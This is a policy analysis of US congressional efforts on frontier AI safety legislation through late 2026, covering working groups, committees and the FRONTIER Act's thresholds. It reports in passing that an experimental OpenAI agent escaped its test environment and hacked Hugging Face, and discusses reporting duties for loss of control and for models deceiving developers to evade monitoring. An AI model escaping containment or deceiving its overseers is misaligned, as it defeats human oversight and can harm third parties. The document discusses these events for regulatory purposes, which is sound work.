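The group's document cited numbered bills on research computing, workforce statistics and small-business loans, but none in its chapter on safeguarding against AI risks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in it.

One idea in the roadmap did point towards a frontier safety statute. The senators suggested basing any rules on what a model can do, or on substitute measures where tests could not yet establish that. Later bills use computing thresholds as such a substitute.

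Earlier that month, Schumer had said the Senate would not wait for a single comprehensive plan. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reported that committees would turn the roadmap into bills. So after nearly a year of briefings and forums, the job of writing binding rules went back to the committees.

### The House task force

The House used a more formal body. In February 2024, Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries launched a task force with 12 members from each party, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Jay Obernolte chaired it, with Ted Lieu as co-chair. The members met more than 100 experts and, on December 17, 2024, published a report of more than 250 pages with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to Claims Journal's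 *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024).

The task force favored a sectoral approach, in which the agencies that already oversee an industry also oversee its use of AI. Business groups liked this approach. In *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the findings closely matched the Chamber's call for "sector-specific, risk-based" governance.

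A sectoral approach works fairly well for a medical device or a lending program, because each already has a regulator, but a general-purpose model has no obvious one. The health regulator might check a hospital's use of the model, but nobody would be responsible for checking before release whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The sectoral approach therefore leaves a large gap where a frontier safety statute would apply.

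NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that in late 2024 Obernolte and Lieu were trying to make the AI Safety Institute permanent by law. One of the institute's main tasks was to set standards for red-teaming. Rounds, from the Senate working group, joined the Senate version, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the organizations that wrote to Congress in support.

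The proposal would have strengthened the government's testing institute without requiring developers to use it. Neither chamber's bill included dedicated funding, and the institute was then operating on a $10 million grant. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the task force, said Republicans would not sign on to anything that might cost money or look like regulation. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," he said. The proposal did not become law.

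### The briefings of September 2026

Interest rose again after two events in summer 2026. In July, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives".

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, invited colleagues to a private one-hour briefing on September 16. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported that the speakers would be the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident.

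Before the briefing, on September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill, which they unveiled a week after the briefing date, would also create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). So for Sanders the briefing was probably more a way to persuade senators than to work out a policy.

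Sanders had tried a public format first. In April he held a panel of American and Chinese researchers, livestreamed from the Capitol, and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

On September 14, Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on how the government tests frontier models, how China obtains advanced chips and how AI might help attackers damage American infrastructure. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

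Senators can get a classified briefing only if officials are willing to give it. In 2023, Schumer led the Senate majority, and a president of his own party could send those officials. In September 2026, he led the minority and had to ask the Trump administration. The White House had kept its August testing framework secret, so a classified briefing was one of the few ways senators could learn how it worked, but they could not have used classified details to explain a bill to voters.

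### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On November 19, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched what they call the first congressional caucus focused on AI safety. It began with 21 Democrats and eight Republicans, including the three co-chairs. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considered the Republican share notable because the White House opposes regulating AI.

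*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists five jobs for the caucus: developing and endorsing bills, responding to AI incidents, keeping congressional offices informed, drawing public attention to AI safety, and giving members outside the committees of jurisdiction a way to contribute.

The caucus's newest role is incident response. After a serious incident, it plans to bring together developers, technical experts and government officials to brief members and staff and suggest what Congress might do. Lau and colleagues add that the caucus will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to assess the causes.

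This could save time, because without it each office has to find its own expert while the news is still breaking, or rely on whichever company calls first. But the caucus cannot compel anyone to appear or hand over records, and it can only respond to incidents it knows about. Ten House members pointed out in a September letter that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face. They concluded that Congress could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to report, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

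New York City's experience also suggests that invitations may not be enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify at a City Council hearing in October only after the council threatened to subpoena them, Speaker Julie Menin said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend even after a subpoena. AI companies may take an invitation from Congress more seriously, especially a private one, but they could refuse when they have the most to hide.

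### Should these meetings be private?

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold his meetings in public. More than three years later, they called the closed forums a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). They argue the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators and left no comprehensive public record. They want the Senate to start the new Congress with public hearings and a timetable for legislation.

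The attendance lists partly support the complaint about access. About half of the attendees at the first forum were company executives. Miller and colleagues note that Schmidt was one of only two people invited to more than one forum, and that Schumer previewed the roadmap at an event hosted by a group Schmidt chairs. The workforce forum is evidence against the complaint, because union representatives outnumbered company representatives there.

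The roadmap's appendix names the participants and links to their written statements, but there is no full public account of the discussion. If an executive told senators that a certain test was impractical, outsiders can't check the claim or quote it back to the company when it opposes a bill.

The senators argued that privacy would help people who seldom talk to each other speak more candidly and challenge each other's views. Private sessions also let lawmakers ask basic questions without embarrassment, and some national security material has to stay classified. The New York hearing gives the argument about candor some support, because Menin grew frustrated with the companies' indirect answers, including on who should be liable when a model causes a death. But she also got four companies on record, under oath, as unable to put a number on the risk of catastrophe, which a private forum could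 not have done.

Hickok and Rotenberg go further and say the closed meetings contributed to the failure of AI bills, because the press and public did not see the need for legislation. This is harder to show. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and Curi notes that Congress has held many AI hearings as well as briefings. Those hearings have not led to a frontier safety statute either. Closed meetings seem a reasonable way for senators to learn the basics, but a poor way to collect companies' claims about their own safety practices.

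The problem of relying on executives extends beyond Schumer's forums. Johnson also wants Congress to sit down with the heads of the AI companies. He told CNN in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than developers to write the rules, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. A caucus or task force with its own technical advisers could narrow that gap.

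### What the groups achieved

The task force's clearest result is experienced sponsors. Obernolte later introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Moran, who now co-chairs the caucus. House leaders may have picked Obernolte and Lieu because they already cared about AI, so the task force may not fully explain their later bills. But it gave the two, a Republican and a Democrat, ten months of practice at agreeing on text.

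Some of that trust lasted. Both signed Beyer's September letter, which asked House leaders to take up AI oversight bills immediately. The letter did not lead to a vote. Johnson canceled the last day of votes that week, and the House left until after the elections. Trust between sponsors also has limits. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan may move ahead with a rewritten FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

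Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story, found that past congressional working groups had not advanced bills beyond "basic proposals and road maps". Democratic senator John Hickenlooper, who wants a select committee on AI, said in November that Congress had made too little progress since Schumer's group began.

The groups also used up time. Schumer's roadmap came out less than eight months before that Congress ended, with an election in between. The House report came out less than three weeks before the end, so any bill based on it had to wait for the next Congress. The FRONTIER Act came 19 months after the report.

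It is less clear that the groups caused the delay. Committees could have written frontier safety bills throughout 2023 and 2024 without Schumer's permission. A working group can give a reluctant chair a reason to wait for its report, but that chair might have done nothing anyway. The groups' more avoidable mistake was finishing so late in a two-year Congress.

### Signs that a group is moving towards a bill

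Early signs of progress on a bill can be misleading, as Senate talks last September showed. Republican Ted Cruz, chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar both hoped to advance a bill on catastrophic risks that Klobuchar was working on. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

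Those talks had support from both parties and from the chairman of a powerful committee, but no published text. Members have to settle who must do what when they write a bill. A group that publishes a bill requiring developers to test their models has gone further than one that encourages committees to consider testing, and further still if the bill names the agency in charge and funds it.

The next signs of progress are sponsors on the committee of jurisdiction, a chair who agrees to schedule a markup, and Republicans and Democrats who keep supporting the bill after others amend it. More briefings, new members and open letters are weaker signs, because a group can produce them for years without agreeing on any duty the law should impose.

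The first useful sign from the new caucus will be an endorsement. Its members include sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the ban on superintelligence. Three members, Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, also released an outline of another bill in November. If the caucus backs all of these or none, committee chairs will learn little about which one could pass. Support for a single bill from most of its Democrats and Republicans early in 2027 would be much stronger evidence.

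## Which committee may write the law

A bill that a caucus endorses still has to get through committee. AI overlaps with so many subjects that a broad AI bill may need the cooperation of several committee chairs, and any of them can slow it down.

### How a bill gets its committees

In the House, the Speaker refers each bill to committee on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who tracks the chamber's rules and precedents. If the Speaker sends a bill to more than one committee, each may consider only its own part. The Speaker can also set a deadline for every committee except the lead one, and a committee that misses it can no longer delay the bill.

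The FRONTIER Act was also referred to a second committee, Science, with a deadline the Speaker would set later, according to LegiScan. The Congressional Record on GovInfo shows the same arrangement for a bill about caregivers' visits, which went to Energy and Commerce and to Ways and Means.

A second referral is routine and often adds little delay. The second committee's chair may agree to skip a markup if the lead committee's chair acknowledges in a letter that the second committee has a claim to the subject. Before agreeing, the second committee's chair can ask for changes to the bill's text.

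The Senate normally sends a bill to the one committee whose subject predominates in it, so sponsors can influence which committee gets a bill by how they write it. A bill that creates a new crime will probably go to Judiciary, while one that sets rules for technology companies is more likely to go to Commerce.

A bill's wording also affects which committee receives it in the House. The AI Kill Switch Act went to Homeland Security, so two committees now have a leading claim to a bill on frontier models, and neither chair can report a bill referred to the other's committee.

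Committee chairs have good reasons to defend their jurisdiction. It lets them decide which bills get a markup and gives them influence with companies and agencies. Each referral also sets a precedent, so a chair who gives up an AI bill this year may lose the next one. Defending jurisdiction can also serve the public, because the committee's staff already know the laws and agencies that a new bill would affect. The House Energy and Commerce Committee describes its own jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorizing committee (one that writes policy rather than deciding how much money agencies get).

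A chair also has power over what members may propose. In June 2026, Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend a bill on measuring data centers' energy and water use so that it would also cover the effects on nearby communities. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that she told the House Science Committee the Republican majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she offered the amendment. She did not know whether the threat came from the chairman, Brian Babin, or from staff. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members shouldn't assume the committee would adopt their ideas. Rivas did not offer the amendment, and the bill passed 34 to 1.

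### Taking apart the Great American AI Act

The June 2026 discussion draft was 269 pages long, and its cover is blank where the committee's name would go. The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The table of contents of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) makes that number believable. The table below matches some of the draft's parts with the House committees that usually handle those subjects. These matches are estimates, because Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the draft, so the Speaker never referred it to any committee.

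| Part of the draft | Likely House committee |
|---|---|
| Transparency and audits for frontier models | Energy and Commerce |
| CAISI, the national AI research resource and testbeds | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Financial crimes using AI, and AI impersonation of federal officials | Judiciary |
| Disclosures under the federal law on mass layoffs | Education and Workforce |
| Renewal of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 | Homeland Security |

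Saxena says the authors split the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject, though many of the parts predated the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft incorporated several existing bipartisan bills, including a longstanding one to establish CAISI in law. In April, Obernolte and Lieu had already combined more than 20 earlier proposals into another package, the American Leadership in AI Act, according to Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026).

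One of the pieces, the CREATE AI Act, would make permanent a shared national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026) recalled that Anna Eshoo had originally sponsored it and that it had been "ready for the finish line" in the previous Congress. It didn't become law then, so Obernolte had to reintroduce it.

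The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills on June 25, rather than 11 in July. The eleventh is probably the USA Act, which concerns American participation in international AI standards. The committee approved it by voice vote in July, alongside bills on earthquakes and geothermal energy.

The contents of the ten June bills help explain why the House Science Committee's record shows no more than one vote against any of them. Several would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, to write voluntary guidelines or run voluntary programs. One would create a national database where companies could choose to report flaws in AI systems. Others would fund scholarships, school materials and worker training. Judging by the committee's summaries, neither these bills nor the USA Act would require a frontier developer to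 test a model or report an accident.

The most relevant of them to frontier safety is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a permanent legal basis. At George Whitesides's request, the committee added a requirement that the center evaluate trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center, up from at most $10 million in fiscal 2026. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. Babin supported a higher figure but wanted to avoid anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill".

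By September 17, none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped Energy and Commerce would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and thought the House could combine the pieces into one bill eligible for a vote in December. There is no sign that the hearing took place. A December vote looks very unlikely because Obernolte had still not backed Trahan's rewrite at the start of the month, as Lau and colleagues reported. The Science bills will lapse in January unless they become law first.

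### What splitting gained and what it cost

Splitting the package let the Science Committee act three weeks after the draft came out, without waiting for other committees to agree on layoffs, bank fraud or safety audits. It also kept the uncontroversial parts out of the fight over the draft's plan to override state laws. A future Congress can reuse the text and point to the nearly unanimous votes.

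The parts that advanced had mostly never faced much resistance. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the binding duties, stayed in the Energy and Commerce Committee, and even that narrower bill needed a second referral. A House member could therefore have voted for ten AI bills without taking a position on any rule for frontier developers.

Splitting a bill also makes bargains harder. A broad bill can give technology companies a national standard, worker advocates better data on job losses and universities more computing power, so each group has a reason to accept the parts it dislikes. Once the universities' bill can reach the floor separately, its supporters have less reason to push for safety audits. Obernolte's plan to reassemble the pieces would restore some of that incentive, but he would need the House's leaders and several committee chairs to agree on the combined text.

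The sponsors' committee positions may explain part of the difference in speed. Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025) noted that Obernolte chaired the Science Committee's subcommittee on research and technology. On Energy and Commerce, he and Trahan were prominent members of the relevant subcommittee but had no leadership roles, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. They could write the FRONTIER Act but not schedule its markup. But a bill with penalties and preemption would have been harder to pass in either committee, so the bills' content probably mattered more than Obernolte's position.

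The new majority changes who schedules the markups. Zoe Lofgren is poised to chair the Science Committee. She named AI as one of three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, though she expected political disputes to make it harder to legislate on than quantum computing or fusion. She could revive the CAISI bill quickly. The Energy and Commerce chair matters more for the FRONTIER Act.

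### The proposals for a new committee

Since early 2025, several members of Congress have proposed creating a single new panel on AI. The table lists the main proposals and what their backers said the panel would do.

| Who | When | Type of committee | Intended role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R) | February 2025 | House select committee | Get bills started, then let existing committees handle them |
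| Ruben Gallego (D) | September 9, 2026 | Senate select committee | Start work with the next Congress |
| Ben Ray Luján (D) | September 24, 2026 | Senate select committee | Hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the standing committees |
| John Hickenlooper (D) | November 19, 2026 | Senate select committee | Bring the Senate's discussion of AI into one place |
| Chris Van Hollen (D) | November 22, 2026 | Joint committee of both chambers | Complement standing committees, which would keep their legislative role |

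Luján made the most detailed argument for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. In a letter to the Senate's two party leaders, quoted by Keith (2026) in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, he wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". He listed affected subjects ranging from biotechnology to financial markets. He thought task forces, caucuses and working groups had helped lawmakers learn, but could not build expertise and oversee the industry for years. MeriTalk adds that he wanted the committee to bring in technical experts. He did not specify who would sit on it or exactly what it would cover.

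House Democrats were considering a select committee of their own in September, according to Hindustan Times. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined to rule one out in October. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

Obernolte had met the same resistance from Republican-led committees a year and a half earlier. He told Axios that existing committees felt "like we want to steal their jurisdiction away", which he denied. He did not mind if two or three committees shared each bill, as long as there was "a nucleus to get it launched". He never got the select committee he wanted, and his big draft bill then ran into the problem of referral to several committees.

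Republican Senator Ted Cruz told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WFTV, that taking AI away from his Commerce Committee and others "makes no sense". Cruz has an interest in protecting his committee's jurisdiction, but his objection is also reasonable. Commerce already has staff who work on technology companies, and he has been discussing catastrophic risk with Democrats. A new committee would need months to hire staff and agree on its rules, which would delay a bill that already interests some senators.

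Ron Wyden, the incoming Democratic chairman of Finance, wanted "to see the specifics" and to know which topics the proposed committee would cover. The request is fair because neither Luján nor Gallego had settled what powers the committee would have, and Finance could lose some of its own. Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the Senate's health and labor committee, did not immediately endorse the idea either. He said AI had to be a priority however Democrats approached it.

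Hickenlooper had tried to get a commitment from both candidates for Democratic leader by withholding his endorsement and writing to them. Van Hollen replied with the proposal for a joint committee. He also promised to pursue basic safety legislation within his first 100 days, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. But Chuck Schumer won on December 1, by 38 votes to 12, according to WPXI's *The Latest*.

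Schumer has not said whether he supports a new committee. Before the vote, his spokeswoman said he was working with incoming committee heads on an AI agenda for January. This suggests he plans to start with the existing committees, though he could still support adding another. The leadership vote is a poor measure of support for the joint committee, because senators were choosing between two leaders and much of the campaign was about other complaints against Schumer.

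A House majority can set up a select committee by itself, often in the first days of a new Congress. In the Senate, Cruz or any other opponent could filibuster the resolution to create one, and Democrats with 56 seats would then need votes from at least four Republicans. A joint committee needs the agreement of both chambers.

### Reporting bills or only investigating

A new committee's most important power would be reporting bills. Congress tried a strong committee in the 1940s and a weak one in 2007.

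After the atomic bombings of Japan, the military affairs committees had a natural claim to atomic energy, and the War Department supported a bill that their chairmen had introduced. In October 1945, the Senate created a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, and gave it the power to send bills to the full Senate. The physicist Edward Condon, who also ran the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), advised the committee. It wrote its own bill, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission, and President Truman signed the result in August 1946.

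That law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five from the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so committee members did not depend on invitations or leaks to learn about secret programs. The committee could report the same text to both chambers, which avoided many of the usual disputes between House and Senate committee chairs. It produced the 1954 act that opened nuclear power to private companies and the 1957 act that limited their liability for accidents.

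Critics came to see the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a promoter of the industry it was meant to oversee. Because it controlled nearly all nuclear legislation, members with doubts about reactor safety had no comparable committee to turn to. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among standing committees. A powerful AI committee could also come to promote the industry it oversees, particularly if its members and staff worked closely with a few developers for decades.

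Speaker Nancy Pelosi set up the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming in 2007. After John Dingell, the Democratic chairman of Energy and Commerce, objected to a rival committee, the House gave it no power to report bills. It could investigate, and in 2008 it subpoenaed documents from the Environmental Protection Agency. Republicans let it lapse after they took control of the House in 2011.

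The select committee's chairman, Ed Markey, got a major climate bill through the House in 2009, by 219 votes to 212, but he did so as a member of Energy and Commerce. By then, House Democrats had replaced Dingell as chairman of Energy and Commerce with Henry Waxman, who sponsored the bill with Markey. The change of chairman probably helped the bill more than the select committee's two years of hearings did. The Senate never voted on the bill.

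Both cases are useful for judging the current proposals, though they differ from AI. In 1945 the technology was a government secret and the standing committees had little experience with it, while today at least a dozen committees have worked on some part of AI. The climate committee's subject covered the whole economy, whereas a frontier safety bill could apply to only a few companies.

Luján and Van Hollen both promised to leave standing committees their powers, which puts their proposals closer to the 2007 model. This should make a new committee easier to create, but the committee could not break a deadlock. If the chair of Commerce did not want to mark up a safety bill, the select committee could do little more than hold hearings about the delay. The House AI task force of 2024 had even less power because its job did not include writing legislation, as GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan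 AI task force* explained.

Appointing senior members of Commerce, Judiciary and Intelligence to the committee could partly solve this, because they can agree on text together and then take it back to their own committees, as Markey could. House Democrats used a similar arrangement for a party commission on AI in December 2025. Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI and Innovation* (2025) names Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the top Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce, as ex officio co-chairs. However, the same people who want to protect their jurisdictions would be designing the compromise.

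Giving a committee a short lifespan may make chairs less nervous, and it gives members a deadline. McMahon's committee went from creation to a signed law in less than a year. Oversight takes longer, though, and a committee that expires after one Congress will struggle to keep technical staff who can earn far more at an AI company. One solution would be to let the committee expire but move its experts to a permanent office that serves every committee.

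Committees can also clash over investigations, even when no bill is at stake. In late November, Jim Himes, a Democrat on House Intelligence, complained that its chairman had left the committee out of interviews with Nvidia executives about how advanced chips reached China. Himes said the committee would pursue the matter next year anyway (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A select committee could combine such inquiries, or it could become another panel seeking the same witnesses.

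A coordinating committee would probably be worth the delay for a comprehensive AI bill. The case is weaker for a narrow frontier safety bill like the FRONTIER Act, which has to get through only two House committees. Jeffries, as Speaker, could give the second committee a deadline without creating a new committee. But the bill would still need a chair at Energy and Commerce who was willing to hold a markup, and a select committee without the power to report bills would not remove that need.

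## What the bill should require of developers

A committee needs a bill before it can hold a markup, but support for AI "guardrails" tends to split once someone writes one. Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. DLA Piper reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, even though Trahan is a Democrat. Ten days after the draft's release, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but found opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

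The sponsors then narrowed the June draft into the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, found that they also tightened deadlines and strengthened enforcement. Nat Purser is policy director at AVERI, an institute that wants audits for every frontier developer. She had worried about the June draft, but Capitol Releases quotes her calling the July bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date".

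The table compares the main proposals as of December 5, 2026.

| Proposal | Which developers | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Bill text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Reports on models and incidents; safety frameworks and outside audits for bigger companies | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Yes |
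| Trahan's November revision | No change reported | Adds wider incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits for AI that helps build AI | No change reported | Outline only |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Outline only |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Makers of the most capable models | Duty of care | Government could block a release; companies could sue | None |
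| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Training cost over $100 million and yearly revenue of at least $500 million | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Homeland Security | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | Anyone building superintelligence, plus a pause above 10^25 operations | Get federal approval for advanced models | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes |
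| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations | Take part in Energy Department testing | No release without taking part | Yes |

Three of the seven proposals have no bill text, so members can support them without agreeing on a threshold or a penalty. For example, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline with sponsors from both parties. The sponsors still have to turn it into a bill, and Obernolte and Trahan ran into trouble at that step.

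### An example using the June draft's numbers

The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates. These companies would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire a licensed outside auditor every six months.

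The draft uses the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Both count only harm caused in one of a few listed ways. A developer must plan for these risks in advance, so its duties apply even if no one has been hurt.

The next table applies the June numbers to several cases and shows how the July U.S. House bill changes the result. All cases except the first are hypothetical.

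| Case | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Framework and audits every six months | The same, plus a yearly check that they follow their frameworks |
| A lab with a 10^26 model, $200 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in recent AI spending | Reports only | Reports, framework and yearly audit |
| A lab with a 10^26 model, billions from investors and no revenue | Outside | Reports only |
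| A hospital that uses someone else's model | Outside | Outside |
| A model gives secret help with a pathogen; 20 people die and 40 are seriously injured | Counts as catastrophic | Counts as catastrophic |
| The same, but 45 people die and nobody else is hurt | Does not count | Does not count |
| A criminal directs a model at every step to build a cyber weapon that does $2 billion in damage | Does not count | Counts, if the help was not publicly available |
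| Thousands of separate AI thefts add up to $3 billion | Arguable | Does not count, because no single incident is large enough |

The OpenAI agent's escape and attack on Hugging Face in July show how the reporting deadlines differ. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that no incident that a leading lab recently disclosed has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. OpenAI would probably still have had to report the escape under both texts as a loss of control, if the model was above the computing threshold.

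OpenAI took about a week to find out what its model had done. The June draft would have given it another 15 days to report, so the government might have learned of the attack about three weeks afterwards. The July bill cuts the reporting period to 72 hours, which would reduce the total to about ten days. Under both versions, the reporting period starts only when the developer notices something, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time.

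The penalties are less of a deterrent for the biggest companies. Both texts allow up to $1 million per violation per day. If a company with $500 million in annual revenue published its framework 30 days late, it could owe $30 million, or 6% of its revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the same fine would be 0.06%. A full year's delay could cost $365 million, which would ruin the first company but still be under 1% of the second's revenue. Courts could also order a company to comply, which is probably a more serious threat to the largest developers than the fines.

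### Which developers the law should cover

A computing threshold is practical because a company can estimate how much computing a training run will use before starting it, so the company knows whether the law applies without waiting for test results or a regulator's decision. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft largely matched the state frontier laws on this point, which would spare companies from tracking several definitions.

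Any fixed computing threshold, such as 10^26 operations, becomes outdated. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will cross the threshold, and the law will cover companies that pose little risk. Better training methods will also let developers build dangerous models with less computing, so some will fall below the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act deals with only the first problem. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the thresholds by regulation and would have to consider doing so at least every two years. The under secretary could not lower them, so if a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be able to help build a biological weapon, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

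Sanders and Casar's bill sets a lower threshold: it would pause models above 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*). This would cover more of the efficient models, but also many more developers.

A capability threshold matches lawmakers' concerns more closely, because a small model that can plan a cyberattack is more dangerous than a huge one that can't. Stan (2026), relaying Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar took this approach. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. A developer might not know at the start of a project whether the law applies, and one that tests carelessly might never find out.

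Revenue and spending thresholds are mainly meant to protect small companies. Lawyers and auditors cost a startup a much larger share of its budget than they cost Google. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Republican Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, liked that it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and left startups alone.

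Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company reaches the middle tier only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For the top tier, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A lab funded by investors could therefore spend $20 billion on AI and never need a safety framework. Changing "and" to "or" would close this gap, and Anthropic's proposal already uses "or". The drawback is that the bill would then cover some companies that spend heavily on AI but don't yet sell much.

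### Which harms should count

The case for a high threshold, such as 50 people or $1 billion, is that it limits the law to disasters that other laws handle badly. A customer defrauded by a chatbot can already sue, but a lawsuit is not much use after a model has helped someone start an epidemic. A high threshold also keeps the bill out of disputes about bias, copyright and jobs, each of which would bring new opponents.

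Many serious accidents would fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for harm. An AI system that killed 30 people would be a national scandal, but the bill would not require a developer to assess that risk in advance if the harm could go no further. The bill also excludes harm that builds up over many incidents, which is a plausible pattern for software that millions of people use at once.

A bill can define an incident more broadly than a catastrophe, so that developers must report warning signs before anyone is harmed. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers must report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The June draft was broader in one respect, because it covered any failure of a model's safety measures. That would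 have caught more warning signs, but it could also have required a report when a model answered a single forbidden question.

### Disclosure or a duty of care

Developers can comply with a pure disclosure law by telling the truth about what they do, however risky it is. A duty of care goes further by requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In the Senate version, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

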